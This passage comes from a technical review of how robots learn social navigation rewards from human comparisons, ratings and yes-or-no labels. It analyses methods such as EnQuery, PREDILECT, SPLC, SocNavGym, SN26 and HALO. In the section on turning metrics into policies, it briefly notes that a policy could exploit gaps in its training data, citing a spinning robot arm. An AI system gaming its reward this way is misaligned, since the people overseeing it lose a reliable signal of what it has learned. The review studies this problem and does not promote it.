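The program then drew two of the four routes at random, after discarding any with a collision or a loop. EnQuery thus produces good pairs, and one could still use information gain to choose among them. A simulated rater always preferred the route that kept a greater minimum distance from the person. For comparison, the researchers gave the same rater random 4-second segments from the ordinary policy's trips in different scenes. They fitted a reward function to each method's answers, mixed it with the task reward and retrained the ordinary policy on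 its stored experience. The table shows averages over ten retrained policies, each tested on 100 trips.

| Policy | Closest distance to the person | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any queries | 1.2 m | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 15 EnQuery pairs | 3.2 m | 89.8% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 15 pairs of random segments | 2.5 m | 93.9% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 60 EnQuery pairs | 2.1 m | 92.4% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
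| 60 pairs of random segments | 2.7 m | 86.8% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

With only 15 answers, the robot trained on EnQuery's pairs kept 3.2 m from the person, compared with 2.5 m for the robot trained on random segments. Most of the increase from the original 1.2 m came from asking people for preferences, regardless of how the pairs were chosen. Random segments added 1.3 m, and EnQuery added another 0.7 m.

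With 60 answers, the order was reversed, with random segments leading to 2.7 m and EnQuery's pairs to only 2.1 m. From about 18 queries on, random segments also gave the more accurate reward function. But the reward function trained on segments predicted choices between EnQuery's whole routes poorly, while the one trained on whole routes predicted choices between segments well.

Oddly, training on four times as many answers made the EnQuery robot's behaviour match the rater's wishes less closely. The researchers report the drop but don't explain it. The length of the routes may be the cause. A detour round the person usually takes more steps than the direct way, so a reward function can predict many of the answers by giving a small reward for every step, whatever the robot does in it. The researchers then shifted the learned rewards so that their average was zero, which would have removed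 this per-step reward. Four-second segments are all the same length, so a reward function can't predict answers about them in this way. Cutting the alternative routes to the same length and training again could test this explanation.

Unlike the random segments, EnQuery's pairs showed whole trips, kept the scene the same, and came from policies trained to differ. The test doesn't show which of these features produced the benefit at 15 queries. If it was mainly the shared scene, engineers could get much of the benefit from two versions of one policy, taken from different stages of training, without training a group of policies.

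The simulated rater always preferred more distance, so 3.2 m counts as better than 2.5 m. A person might not notice the difference, and might care more that the robot ran out of time on 6.8 per cent of its trips instead of 2.4 per cent. People later judged pairs made this way in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, but that study compared displays, not ways of choosing queries.

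### How much selection helps with real people

To measure the benefit for navigation, researchers would have to give some raters selected pairs and others the same number of random pairs, train a robot on each set of answers, and have people who have encountered both robots judge them. The main navigation studies have not done this. The comparison between FAPL and APL can't show the benefit of selecting pairs, because both methods selected their queries actively. Wilde and colleagues didn't include random queries in their study with real users, and EnQuery, which did include them, had no real users.

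The best evidence from people comes from tasks other than navigation. The study of easy questions by Bıyık and colleagues shows that the rule for choosing questions matters to raters and to the result, but it compared information gain with volume removal, which has a known flaw. In their simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. So a poor rule can do harm, but no one has measured how much a good rule improves on random choice when real people judge a robot in a corridor.

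Until someone measures how well different ways of choosing pairs work for a robot among people, the simplest ones look the most sensible. Engineers can show raters two trajectories with the same start and goal, leave out pairs that look alike, and offer an "about equal" button. These steps don't require an accurate model of the rater. A more elaborate rule for choosing pairs makes sense mainly when the reward has only a few weights, because the program can then keep track of which weight values are plausible.

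## How much human feedback is needed?

Navigation studies have used from 15 to more than a million answers as feedback. The table lists the studies roughly from fewest to most answers.

| Study | Judgements | Who gave them | What else the program had | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EnQuery* | 15 to 60 comparisons | A simulated rater | A trained policy and its task reward | A reward function and an adjusted policy |
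| Choi and colleagues | 100 comparisons | Five people | A policy trained on many settings | Seven settings |
| Keselman and colleagues, SortCMA | About 380 comparisons for a full search | The researchers | A working planner and a formula for close calls | 12 settings |
| Holk and colleagues, PREDILECT | 400 comparisons, many with a typed reason | 20 people | A policy trained beforehand | A reward function and a policy |
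| Wilde and colleagues | Up to 20 comparisons per person | 31 people | About 21 traffic rules per person | What each rule is worth in seconds |
| *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* | 775 comparisons for each of three displays | 31 people | A task reward | Three reward functions and policies |
| Wang and colleagues, FAPL | 1,500 comparisons | Ten people | 500 demonstrations and 3,000 exploratory trips | A reward function and a policy |
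| Chen and colleagues, SPLC | 2,000 comparisons | A simulated rater | 500,000 recorded time steps | A reward function and a policy |
| NaviSTAR | 5,000 comparisons | More than ten people | FAPL's training method | A reward function and a policy |
| CHOP | 1,127,520 comparisons | Eight people | Recordings of people driving robots | A reward function and adjusted policies |

EnQuery needed the fewest answers, but it also had the easiest task, because its simulated rater's preferences depended only on distance from a person and its answers were always correct. If a perfect answer to a well-chosen query carries 1 bit of information, an answer from someone who errs 10 per cent of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one from someone who errs 20 per cent of the time carries about 0.28. A program would need roughly two to four times as many answers from such people to learn the same thing, even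 if their preferences were just as simple.

The answers also cover different amounts of driving. FAPL's raters compared pairs of 35-step segments, so their 1,500 answers covered 105,000 steps. SPLC's segments have 15 steps, so its 2,000 answers covered 60,000. In CHOP, a rater compared lines drawn on a single camera image.

The methods also differ in how much they have to learn. SortCMA tunes 12 settings in a planner that can already drive the robot, while a reward network has thousands of weights. FAPL's raters even had to teach the robot to reach its goal.

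In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots with feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions. This shows that a little feedback can go far, but the percentage alone isn't enough to work out how much is needed, because it also depends on how long the agent trains. If the agent trained for twice as long with the same feedback, the percentage would halve.

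Most of these numbers also show how much feedback the researchers chose to collect, which may be more or less than the robot needed. Finding the minimum would require training the same robot on, say, 100, 400 and 1,600 answers and seeing where people stop noticing an improvement. EnQuery compared several amounts, and its robot kept further from the person after 15 answers than after 60.

### The raters' time

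PREDILECT gives enough detail to estimate the labour roughly. A session lasted about 25 minutes and contained 20 comparisons, or 75 seconds for each. A comparison alone would take less time, because the session included a tutorial and a questionnaire, and half the raters also typed reasons. At that pace, 400 comparisons take 8 hours and 20 minutes and cost about $83, since the raters earned about $10 an hour. Holk and colleagues recruited 43 people and excluded three who failed an attention check, so a small part of the cost is for unusable answers.

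FAPL's 1,500 comparisons would take 31 hours at the same pace, and NaviSTAR's 5,000 would take 104 hours and cost about $1,040. CHOP's comparisons would take more than 23,000 hours, or about 2,900 hours for each of the eight raters, so the raters must have worked far faster.

Collecting a few thousand comparisons is therefore practical for a company that trains one robot and sells it widely. It is much harder if every building, or every resident, needs a separate set. Raters for a laboratory study are also easier to find than residents willing to spend an evening comparing videos of a parcel robot.

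### Asking for a reason

Holk and colleagues designed PREDILECT to reduce the number of questions by getting more information from each. After GPT-4 sorts a rater's typed reason, the program must identify which part of the video the rater meant.

The program first calculates the distance to people, the distance to the goal and the speed at every step of the chosen segment. For each feature in the reason, it finds the fixed-length stretch where the value was highest or lowest, and marks it as good if the rater approved and bad if not. One rater, for example, liked a robot that drove more slowly and came less close to hitting people and walls. GPT-4 listed distance to people as "positive, high" and speed as "positive, low", so the program would mark the stretch furthest from people and the slowest stretch as good. Given a very similar reason, GPT-4 listed speed as "negative, high", which marks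 the fastest stretch as bad. Both labels favour a slower robot but change the reward at different moments.

The chosen stretch may not be the one the rater had in mind. If someone praises a robot for not hitting anybody, they are probably thinking of how it steered round a person. But the chosen stretch, where the robot was furthest from everyone, may show it alone in a corner. Rewarding that stretch still teaches the robot that distance is good, but not how to pass someone.

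The marks enter the training through two extra terms in the loss. For a marked stretch that ends at step j, the program adds up the learned rewards, giving less weight to earlier steps:

G = r(j) + β · r(j − 1) + β² · r(j − 2) + …

The paper prints the complete loss as follows, with a₊ and a₋ as the weights of the two terms:

loss = comparison loss + a₊ · (average G of good stretches) − a₋ · (average G of bad stretches)

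The method is meant to raise the reward for good stretches and lower it for bad ones, but with positive weights this formula does the reverse. For example, cutting the average G of the good stretches from 2 to 1 reduces the loss by a₊, so training would make those stretches less rewarding. Either the signs must be reversed or the weights must be negative. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the robots behaved as intended, but anyone who programs the method from the paper would need to correct it.

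Even with the right signs, the extra terms have no lower limit, so training could keep reducing the loss by assigning ever higher rewards to good stretches. The comparison loss would not always prevent this. A common solution is to limit the reward network's output to a fixed range.

Holk and colleagues first tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a two-legged figure that runs (Cheetah). A program acted as the rater. It chose the segment with the higher true reward, except for the 10 per cent of the time when it gave the wrong answer, and it named a feature whenever its value crossed a threshold. With 200 answers, PREDILECT learned faster than ordinary comparison learning did with 400. In Cheetah it ended with a reward of 2,378. Training on the marked moments alone gave only 635 from 200 queries and 968 from 400, so they were useful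 in addition to the comparisons but could not replace them.

This test made the reasons unusually helpful. The simulated rater's feature was forward speed in Cheetah and the distance from fingertip to target in Reacher, which make up most of the true reward in each task, so each reason came close to revealing that reward. People near a robot, by contrast, care about more than one thing and don't always know which one decided their choice.

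The test with people started both groups from the same segments and pairs, which makes the comparison fairer. The robot trained with reasons levelled off at a higher reward, but the two reward levels are comparable only if the same reward function scored both robots. A second result is easier to interpret. The robot could strengthen or weaken the social force that pushed it away from people. When the program used only the reasons about safety, the robot kept this force high throughout training. The robot trained on comparisons alone gradually reduced it, perhaps to reach the goal sooner. Engineers can therefore train on what raters said about one subject, which bare comparisons don't allow. However, training only on the remarks about safety reflects the engineers' priorities as well as the raters'.

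GPT-4 agreed with the human labeller on features in 86 per cent of cases, on approval in 77 per cent and on high or low in 80 per cent. These figures match 30, 27 and 28 out of 35, so the check may have covered only 35 items. If so, the true rate for features could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 94 per cent. Mistakes about approval do the most harm, because they label a good moment as bad. Even when the model and the labeller named the same feature, they disagreed about approval 13 per cent of the time. GPT-4 misread speed most often, perhaps because a fast robot can be efficient or frightening.

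Halving the number of queries saves raters no time if writing a sentence takes as long as judging another pair, and Holk and colleagues don't report separate session times for the two groups. The list of features also limits what the program can learn from a written reason. If a rater wrote that the robot drove between two people who were talking, the program would lose the most useful part of the reason, because none of the three features covers conversations.

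### Marking the moment by hand

*Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Holk, 2025) explains that an ordinary comparison treats the whole of the preferred trajectory as preferred, even if the rater liked one part and disliked another. To address this, *POLITE* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) also lets raters highlight where the robot did well and where it did badly.

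Suppose a robot drives smoothly down a hall for ten seconds, cuts in front of someone, and drives smoothly for another ten. If the rater prefers a different trip, the program has to treat every part of this one as a possible cause until other answers narrow it down. If the rater also highlights the moment when the robot cuts in, that one highlight identifies the cause immediately. The rater doesn't need to name a feature, and no language model has to interpret the rater's words, so a highlight can also mark the moment when a robot interrupts a conversation.

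However, the highlight marks when something went wrong, not what went wrong. If the robot was also moving fast at that moment, the program may wrongly learn to penalise speed. Highlights and reasons would work well together, since reasons give the cause. Neither helps much if the reward function lacks the relevant input.

### Stretching the answers already given

A program can also get more training data without asking raters more questions, and *SURF* (2022) combines two ways of doing this. When the current reward function predicts with high confidence which of two unlabelled segments a person would prefer, the program adds that prediction to the training data as if a person had given it. The program also uses data augmentation, cropping segments that people have compared to make slightly different ones and keeping the original answer.

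The first of these methods can reinforce an existing mistake. Suppose the reward function scores robots highly for moving slowly rather than for leaving room, an error of the kind Tien and colleagues studied. It will predict with high confidence that the slower robot is preferred in the unlabelled pairs, and the program will then train it on those predictions. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't solve this, because the wrong predictions also have high confidence.

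Marta, Holk and colleagues (2024), in *SEQUEL*, make new queries from old ones. Like VARIQuery, their program compresses segments with a variational autoencoder. It can then create a segment between two existing ones by interpolating between their compressed versions:

z_new = (1 − t) · z₁ + t · z₂

With t = 0.1, the new segment is nearly the same as the first, and with t = 0.5 it is halfway between the two. SEQUEL keeps the new queries close to ones that people have answered and avoids those where the reward function's prediction is too uncertain. This aims to add variety while staying true to what the raters meant. Marta and colleagues found that the reward function generalised better with no additional human answers. They also ran experiments with people in simulated social navigation.

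The method assumes that people judge similar movements similarly, which is usually reasonable but can fail in a crowd. For example, the midpoint between a path that passes someone on the left and one that passes them on the right leads straight into them. A good autoencoder might avoid creating such a segment, and staying near the original queries reduces the risk. The new queries also add no information about what people want. If none of the raters saw a robot wait at a doorway, interpolating between trips that never stop is unlikely to produce an example of waiting.

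Engineers can also reuse a reward function for another task. Marta investigated doing this with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the trained network's weights fixed and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but a correction of rank 4 has only 2,048. Because there are fewer numbers to fit, a robot moving from an office to a hospital might need only feedback about hospitals. Reusing the reward function would help least where people in the two places want opposite things.

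### Labels from a rule

SPLC, a method by Chen and colleagues, uses no human labels. It trains on a fixed set of simulator recordings in which a robot moved among six pedestrians steered by ORCA. The robot reached its goal on 76.2 per cent of the recorded trips and collided on 23.6 per cent. SPLC draws 2,000 random pairs of 15-step segments from these recordings and labels each pair by a rule.

If collisions decide the pair, the winner gets a label of 0.9 and the loser 0.1. If progress decides it, the label is about 0.7 to 0.3, and the program adjusts these two numbers for risk, meaning the share of steps that the robot spent in a pedestrian's danger zone. If D is the first segment's risk minus the second's, divided by the range of risk in the data, the adjustment is

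α = 0.1 · tanh(D)

The tanh function flattens out for large inputs. The program subtracts α from the first segment's label and adds it to the second's.

Suppose the first segment made more progress but was also riskier, with D = 0.5. Since tanh(0.5) is about 0.46, α is about 0.046, and the label changes from (0.7, 0.3) to about (0.65, 0.35). The label still favours the first segment, and would do so even with the largest possible difference in risk, D = 1, which gives (0.62, 0.38). So the label favours a robot that spends all 15 steps dangerously close to people over one that stays clear of them throughout, as long as the first robot doesn't hit anyone and ends up a centimetre further ahead.

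These fractions also determine how large the differences in reward should be. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2. The label of 0.7 for greater progress at equal risk corresponds to a difference of 0.85, which the adjustment can reduce to no less than 0.51. The numbers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 therefore function much like the weights in a handcrafted reward.

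Chen and colleagues used the learned reward with three algorithms that learn from recordings (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). They compared it with a handcrafted reward, a reward learned from human-labelled comparisons, and a method designed to cope with wrong answers. The table gives the share of 500 test trips that reached the goal, then the share that ended in a collision.

| Algorithm | Handcrafted reward | Human-labelled comparisons | Method for wrong answers | SPLC's rule |
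|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% / 6.2% | 93.2% / 6.8% | 92.2% / 7.8% | 94.6% / 5.4% |
| CQL | 36.4% / 63.6% | 82.6% / 17.4% | 86.2% / 13.8% | 95.4% / 4.6% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% / 13.0% | 62.2% / 7.0% | 79.0% / 12.6% | 90.6% / 7.4% |

SPLC reached the goal most often with all three algorithms. Its success rate never fell below 90.6 per cent, whereas each of the other methods fell below 80 per cent with at least one algorithm. With IQL, it beat the handcrafted reward by only six trips in 500, which could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues write that SPLC-IQL improved on every measure, but its successful trips took 11.37 seconds, slightly longer than the 11.10 seconds for the robot trained on human labels.

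The researchers tested the robots by nearly the same standards as the rule. SPLC ranks segments higher if they have no collisions and more progress, and the tests measured collisions, success and travel time. A robot trained on people's answers may do worse on these measures because its raters wanted something else. With TD3BC, the robot trained on human labels ran out of time on 30.8 per cent of its trips but collided slightly less often than SPLC's. It may have been too timid to be useful or may have waited more for people, but nobody asked pedestrians to judge either robot. The paper also doesn't report how many people supplied the human labels or how consistent they were, so the result can't show that a rule is better than human raters in general.

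SPLC's labels can hardly be called preferences, since they reflect only the opinion of the engineers who ranked collisions above progress and progress above risk. Chen and colleagues regard the subjectivity of human labellers as a source of bias. That is a reasonable concern for collisions, which a rule detects more reliably than a tired rater. For comfort, though, the robot is supposed to learn what people feel. A robot that stops to let someone through a door makes no progress while it waits, so SPLC's rule ranks it below one that squeezes past without touching them.

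The method does make a handcrafted standard easier to use. Engineers only have to say which of two segments is better, and the network learns a reward for every step, including those long before a collision. This could explain the good results with CQL and TD3BC. The standard can be a short list of priorities, which could even come from a survey of the people who will meet the robot.

Researchers could easily check whether the rule agrees with people by showing raters 200 of the pairs in which one robot made more progress and the other took fewer risks, and counting how often they choose the same robot as the rule. That would measure the agreement to within about 7 percentage points and take about four hours at the labelling pace in PREDILECT. Labelling all 2,000 pairs by hand would take about 42 hours and cost around $420, so the rule saves roughly one person's working week.

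Simulated raters are also common outside navigation. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* attributes this to the cost and complexity of studies with people. A simulated rater is often the better choice for comparing two learning algorithms, because the researchers know the right answer, but its ratings aren't evidence of what people in a corridor want.

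### Could a vision-language model be the rater?

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could judge far more pairs than people have time for. Unlike SPLC's rule, it might recognise a conversation, a queue or someone on crutches without an engineer defining them. Its usefulness depends mainly on how often its choices match those of the people who share the corridor with the robot.

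PREDILECT offers only indirect evidence, because GPT-4 read raters' written comments and did not watch the robot. Even with those comments, it misjudged their approval or disapproval in almost a quarter of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models would probably do better. But predicting a rater's choice from a video is harder than interpreting their stated reason, because the model must also estimate distances and speeds.

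A fair test would use the same pairs for the model and for several people. Guessing gives 50 per cent agreement, and people don't always agree with each other, so the model should be compared with how well one person predicts the others' choices. The pairs also need to include difficult ones, because a model could score well on a set full of collisions and still be useless for deciding between a robot that waits and one that politely goes round.

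The kind of error matters as much as the error rate. More labels will largely make up for a model that mislabels a random 20 per cent of pairs, but not if the 20 per cent are all the pairs in which a robot interrupts a conversation, because the robot will then learn to interrupt however many labels it is trained on. Engineers could use a model for the obvious cases and people for the rest, but they would need to check some of the obvious cases too, since the model may be confident about the pairs it gets wrong.

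## What can be learned from ratings and yes-or-no answers?

Rating each trip separately, for example from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect), can show whether it was any good, whereas the better trip in a comparison may still be rude. Scores also show how strong a preference is. Two trips scored 90 and 20 are further apart than two scored 60 and 55, but a comparison would give the same answer for both pairs.

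Ratings also simplify training. The program doesn't need a model of how people choose, because it can fit a network to the scores by regression, reducing the average of

(predicted score − rater's score)²

Ratings fix the scale and zero point of the reward, which comparisons leave open. They are also more practical for large numbers of trips. A hundred trips form 4,950 pairs, but a hundred scores are enough to rank them all.

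That order is reliable only if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Suppose a strict rater would give a good trip 55 and a poor one 20, while a lenient rater would give them 90 and 65. If the strict rater sees only the good trip and the lenient rater sees only the poor one, the poor trip gets the higher score, even though both raters would prefer the good one. Engineers can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores, if the raters saw a similar mix of trips.

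### Scoring scenes and short clips

In *SocNav1*, Manso, Núñez and colleagues (2019) collected 9,280 scores for scenes in which nothing moved. The 12 raters, all living in Spain, saw drawings of a room from above, with a robot, people, objects and lines between those who were interacting. They used a slider to score, from 0 to 100, how much the robot disturbed people.

Three people scored the same 500 scenes, and two of them gave more extreme scores than the third. But each scored about 320 scenes above 50, so they agreed more on how many scenes were good than on how good or bad each one was.

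The researchers told raters to feel free to express their opinions, but also gave them guidelines. Raters were to give at most 20 points to a robot that entered the space between two interacting people, and to treat closer distances as more acceptable in crowded rooms. A network trained on these scores therefore learns partly what the raters felt and partly what the researchers told them. Manso and colleagues acknowledge that raters had to imagine how they would feel, because none of them met a robot.

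*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues, 2021) added movement. For its dataset, SocNav2, six people scored 13,406 simulated four-second clips, judging only the last second of each. They gave one score for how little the robot disturbed people and another that also included its progress towards the goal.

The researchers trained a graph neural network on these scores. The network represents each person, object and wall as a node, and updates each node's description using the nodes linked to it. Two people who are talking are linked, which gives the network information that most navigation rewards lack. In one test scene, the network gave low scores to robot positions between two people who were interacting. When the researchers removed the link between them, it scored the same positions as acceptable. A real robot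 would still have to work out from its sensors who was talking to whom.

The network also tolerated closer distances in crowded rooms. The guidelines had told the raters to score this way, so this doesn't show that the raters held the norm themselves.

The network's mean squared error was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 19 points out of 100. Bachiller and colleagues compare this with 0.037 for people, measured between a rater's scores and the average of eight scores from four raters. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different clips. It is also somewhat unfair to the network, which had to predict single scores, while each rater was compared with an average that included their own scores.

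### Using the scores as a reward

Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *SocNavGym*, used a network of this kind to train a robot in simulation. They compared two rewards, both of which paid 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. The handcrafted reward also paid for progress towards the goal, except within 0.6 m of a person, where it gave a penalty that grew as the robot came closer. The learned version instead paid at every other step

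β × progress + δ × (score − 1)

Here the score runs from 0 for extreme disturbance to 1 for none, and β and δ are weights.

For each reward, they trained a policy in three kinds of room and tested it on 100 trips. The first room contained one person. The second contained a standing group, a walking group and someone who could stop to use a laptop. The third was the same, except that people could also join or leave groups. Each cell of the table gives the result for the handcrafted reward first, then the learned reward.

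| Result | One person | Groups | Groups that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 10% / 26% | 50% / 8% | 53% / 4% |
| Hit a person, object or wall | 9% / 6% | 2% / 12% | 13% / 1% |
| Hit a person | 2% / 2% | 0% / 6% | 1% / 1% |
| Closest distance to a person | 2.56 m / 2.53 m | 1.46 m / 1.92 m | 1.38 m / 1.74 m |
| Time within 0.45 m of someone | 2.1% / 0.4% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 0.2% / 1.1% |

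The results are mixed, although Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned reward produced better social behaviour. In the rooms with groups, the robot trained on this reward reached its goal far more often and usually kept further away from people. But it also spent more time within 0.45 m of someone, and in one of these rooms it hit people on 6 per cent of its trips, while the other robot hit no one. The network's estimate of the disturbance it caused was much lower, but the robot had been trained to reduce that estimate.

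The handcrafted reward was also a weak baseline, since its robot ran out of time on half its trips in the rooms with groups. The reason may be that its formula has no penalty for time as long as the robot keeps its distance. The learned reward subtracts something whenever the score is below 1, so its robot has a reason to hurry in a room full of people. Adding a small penalty per step to the handcrafted reward would show how much of the improvement came from the raters' opinions. The comparison also lacks people's judgments of either robot.

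### Scoring a whole trip

Four seconds is too short to show whether a detour was worthwhile. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected scores for whole trips and trained a network, SN26, to predict them. The aim was a standard measure for comparing navigation methods, and the paper suggested that engineers could also use it to train policies.

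They gathered 4,427 trajectories, 182 of them from real robots, and made more versions by removing walls. Raters watched each trajectory from above, read a short description of the robot's task, and rated it on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

49 people gave 6,481 scores. Everyone was supposed to answer the same 15 control questions, five of them twice. The researchers excluded 15 people who did not answer all of these, which left 34. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of about 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

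To find the group's opinion, they averaged the control scores of raters whose repeated answers agreed with a kappa above 0.4. They then removed anyone whose repeated answers had a kappa below 0.1, or whose agreement with the group's opinion was below 0.2. They set the minimum for repeated answers so low because, with only five repeated questions, a single slip can change kappa a lot.

Eight people fell below the minimum for repeated answers and six below the minimum for agreement with the group. The final data contain 4,402 scores from 22 people, which implies that two people failed both tests.

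SN26 is a recurrent network, so it processes a trip one time step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its inputs include the robot's position and speed, the distance to the nearest person, collisions, and the number of people within 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m. After the last step, it outputs a single score between 0 and 1.

To account for the task, the researchers gave its description to the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for ten numbers from 0 to 100. These represented, for example, how urgent the task was, how far the robot should stay from people, and how justified it would be to bump into someone. The researchers added the numbers to SN26's inputs.

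On 211 test trajectories, SN26's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the raters' scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. No single handcrafted measure had a correlation stronger than about 0.42, even with rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores. The measures with the strongest correlations were the time spent within 0.4 m of people and the largest number of people that close at once. Reaching the goal had a correlation of 0.37.

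This shows that no single standard measure captures what the raters thought of a trip. But SN26 combines many of these measures, so it had a large advantage over each of them alone. A fairer baseline would be a weighted sum of the same measures, fitted to the same scores. If that reached 0.75, for example, most of the gain would come from combining the measures rather than from the recurrent network.

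SN26's predictions were off by 0.16 on average for individual scores, but by only 0.05 for the average scores on the control questions. Much of the error on individual scores therefore probably comes from differences between raters, which no network could predict from the trip alone.

The task description made less difference than one might expect. Removing the inputs for urgency and preferred speed raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, while removing the collision inputs raised it to 0.190. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent answers from the language model. The ten numbers also overlap, so when a few are removed, the others still carry much of the same information. In constructed examples, though, the task clearly changed the scores. A slow robot scored close to zero when looking for a fire extinguisher, but lost much less when checking who was in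 the office.

Unlike the networks trained on SocNav1 and SocNav2, SN26 has no input that marks a conversation, so it can't detect when a robot interrupts one.

### When raters disagree with the group

Checking whether raters agree with the group catches people with unusual opinions as well as the careless raters that a check for consistent answers to repeated questions would catch. By the paper's numbers, the agreement check removed four of the 26 people who had passed the consistency check, only because they disagreed with the others. These four may have misunderstood the slider or wanted something different from a robot.

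Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues write that the screening makes the data more reliable and more representative. It probably does make the scores more reliable, but removing people for their opinions makes a sample less representative. If 15 per cent of residents want a robot to keep moving when most want it to stop, a metric trained on the screened scores will use the majority's preference as the norm. The screening may also raise the reported correlation, because the test scores come from the same 22 people.

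Keeping the dissenters would not be enough, because regression predicts an average. If half the raters score a trip 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the best prediction is 0.5, which matches neither group's opinion. It would be more informative to keep everyone who answers consistently, predict the spread of scores as well as the average, and report how well the metric fits the dissenters. The choice of raters matters too. SocNav1's raters all lived in Spain, while *Bi3* (2026), a newer dataset of people's impressions of robots, includes participants from two cultures.

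### From a metric to a policy

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues did not train a policy on SN26, and as of December 2026 nobody else appears to have published one trained on it. Other researchers still rely on handcrafted measures. For example, *RESONATE*, a November 2026 testbed for service robots, uses ten established numerical metrics and treats the choice of metrics as an open problem.

Using SN26 as a reward would also be harder than using SocNavGym's network, which scores every step. SN26 gives one score for a whole trip and doesn't show which movements raised or lowered it. A policy could also exploit gaps in the training data, as Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm did.

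### Predicting ratings from people's reactions

Robots could get much more feedback if they could estimate a person's rating without asking. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023) with 60 people who followed a guide robot through a warehouse in virtual reality. The robot usually drove sensibly but sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way. The simulation paused regularly so that people could rate, from 1 to 5, how competent and surprising the robot was and how clear its intentions were.

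The researchers then trained several models to predict these ratings from eight seconds of movement, gaze and facial expressions. They also asked 100 people online to guess the ratings from replays. For competence, the best model predicted the exact rating 52 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the online observers. The positions and movements of the robot and the people around it were much more useful than faces.

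The models had difficulty predicting the exact rating a new person would give. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.25, while random guessing scored about 0.2 in a similar test. When the models only had to separate poor performance from the rest, their score rose to 0.62. This suggests that a robot could detect when something has gone wrong, but not fine differences in how people feel about its performance.

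Zhang and colleagues also recruited 45 passers-by at Yale University to follow a real robot. Models trained on these people's answers scored about 0.6 on the simpler task, and models trained only on virtual-reality data did slightly worse. But spinning and driving the wrong way are obvious mistakes, and it would be harder to tell from someone's movements whether a robot had passed a little too close. The robot was also guiding the participants, so their view of its competence may differ from a bystander's sense of comfort.

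*Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly used perceived competence to test predictions and have not used it to change how a robot drives. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) describes a later method that looks for alternative behaviour when predicted competence is low, and reports that this raised the perceived competence of poor navigation by 83 per cent.

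### Turning yes-or-no answers into a ranking

For *HALO*, Seneviratne and colleagues asked people even simpler questions. Annotators looked at camera frames from robots driven by people and answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving poorly. If nothing important had changed in the next frame, they could keep their answers. They labelled about 107,000 frames from an existing dataset this way. The researchers added about 33,000 frames of their own, mostly from short trips that were heading for a collision, because the existing recordings showed few mistakes.

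For each frame, the program considers 25 actions, made up of five speeds and five turning rates centred on the operator's action. It gives each turning rate ω a weight based on its distance from the operator's choice ω*:

weight = exp(−|ω − ω*| / τ)

It does the same for speed and multiplies the two results. The temperature τ determines how quickly the weight falls, and the annotator's answers determine τ. Suppose the operator drove straight on and the annotator says that the robot could turn left but not right. With τ = 1 for left turns and 0.3 for right turns, the weights are

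- straight on: 1
- slight left: 0.37
- sharp left: 0.14
- slight right: 0.04
- sharp right: 0.001

The printed formula has only one temperature for turning, which would treat left and right alike, so the program presumably uses a different value for each side. If the annotator reports danger, a correction replaces the operator's action at the centre. The correction is usually slower and includes a sharp turn.

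The program then fits a reward function to the ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. For three actions ranked A, B, C, the probability of the ranking is the probability of choosing A from all three, times the probability of choosing B from the remaining two:

P = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) + exp(R_C)) × exp(R_B) / (exp(R_B) + exp(R_C))

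*HALO* ranks 25 actions, which puts 300 pairs in order, but the annotator did not compare each pair. The four answers about turning and speed provide at most four bits of information, and the rest of the order comes from the researchers' assumption that actions closer to the operator's are better. The operator's action always ranks first unless someone reports a problem. *HALO* therefore learns from both demonstrations and judgements. Its questions are also about what the robot can do, rather than what people nearby would like it to do.

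Seneviratne and colleagues tested the reward on a wheeled robot in three places with pedestrians, with ten trips per method in each. The table shows how many trips reached the goal without a collision. Lidar is a laser sensor that measures distances.

| Method | Outdoor crossing | Pavement in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 8 | 9 | 8 |
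| Policy trained on a handcrafted reward with lidar | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary planner with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| The same planner with the learned reward | 7 | 7 | 4 |

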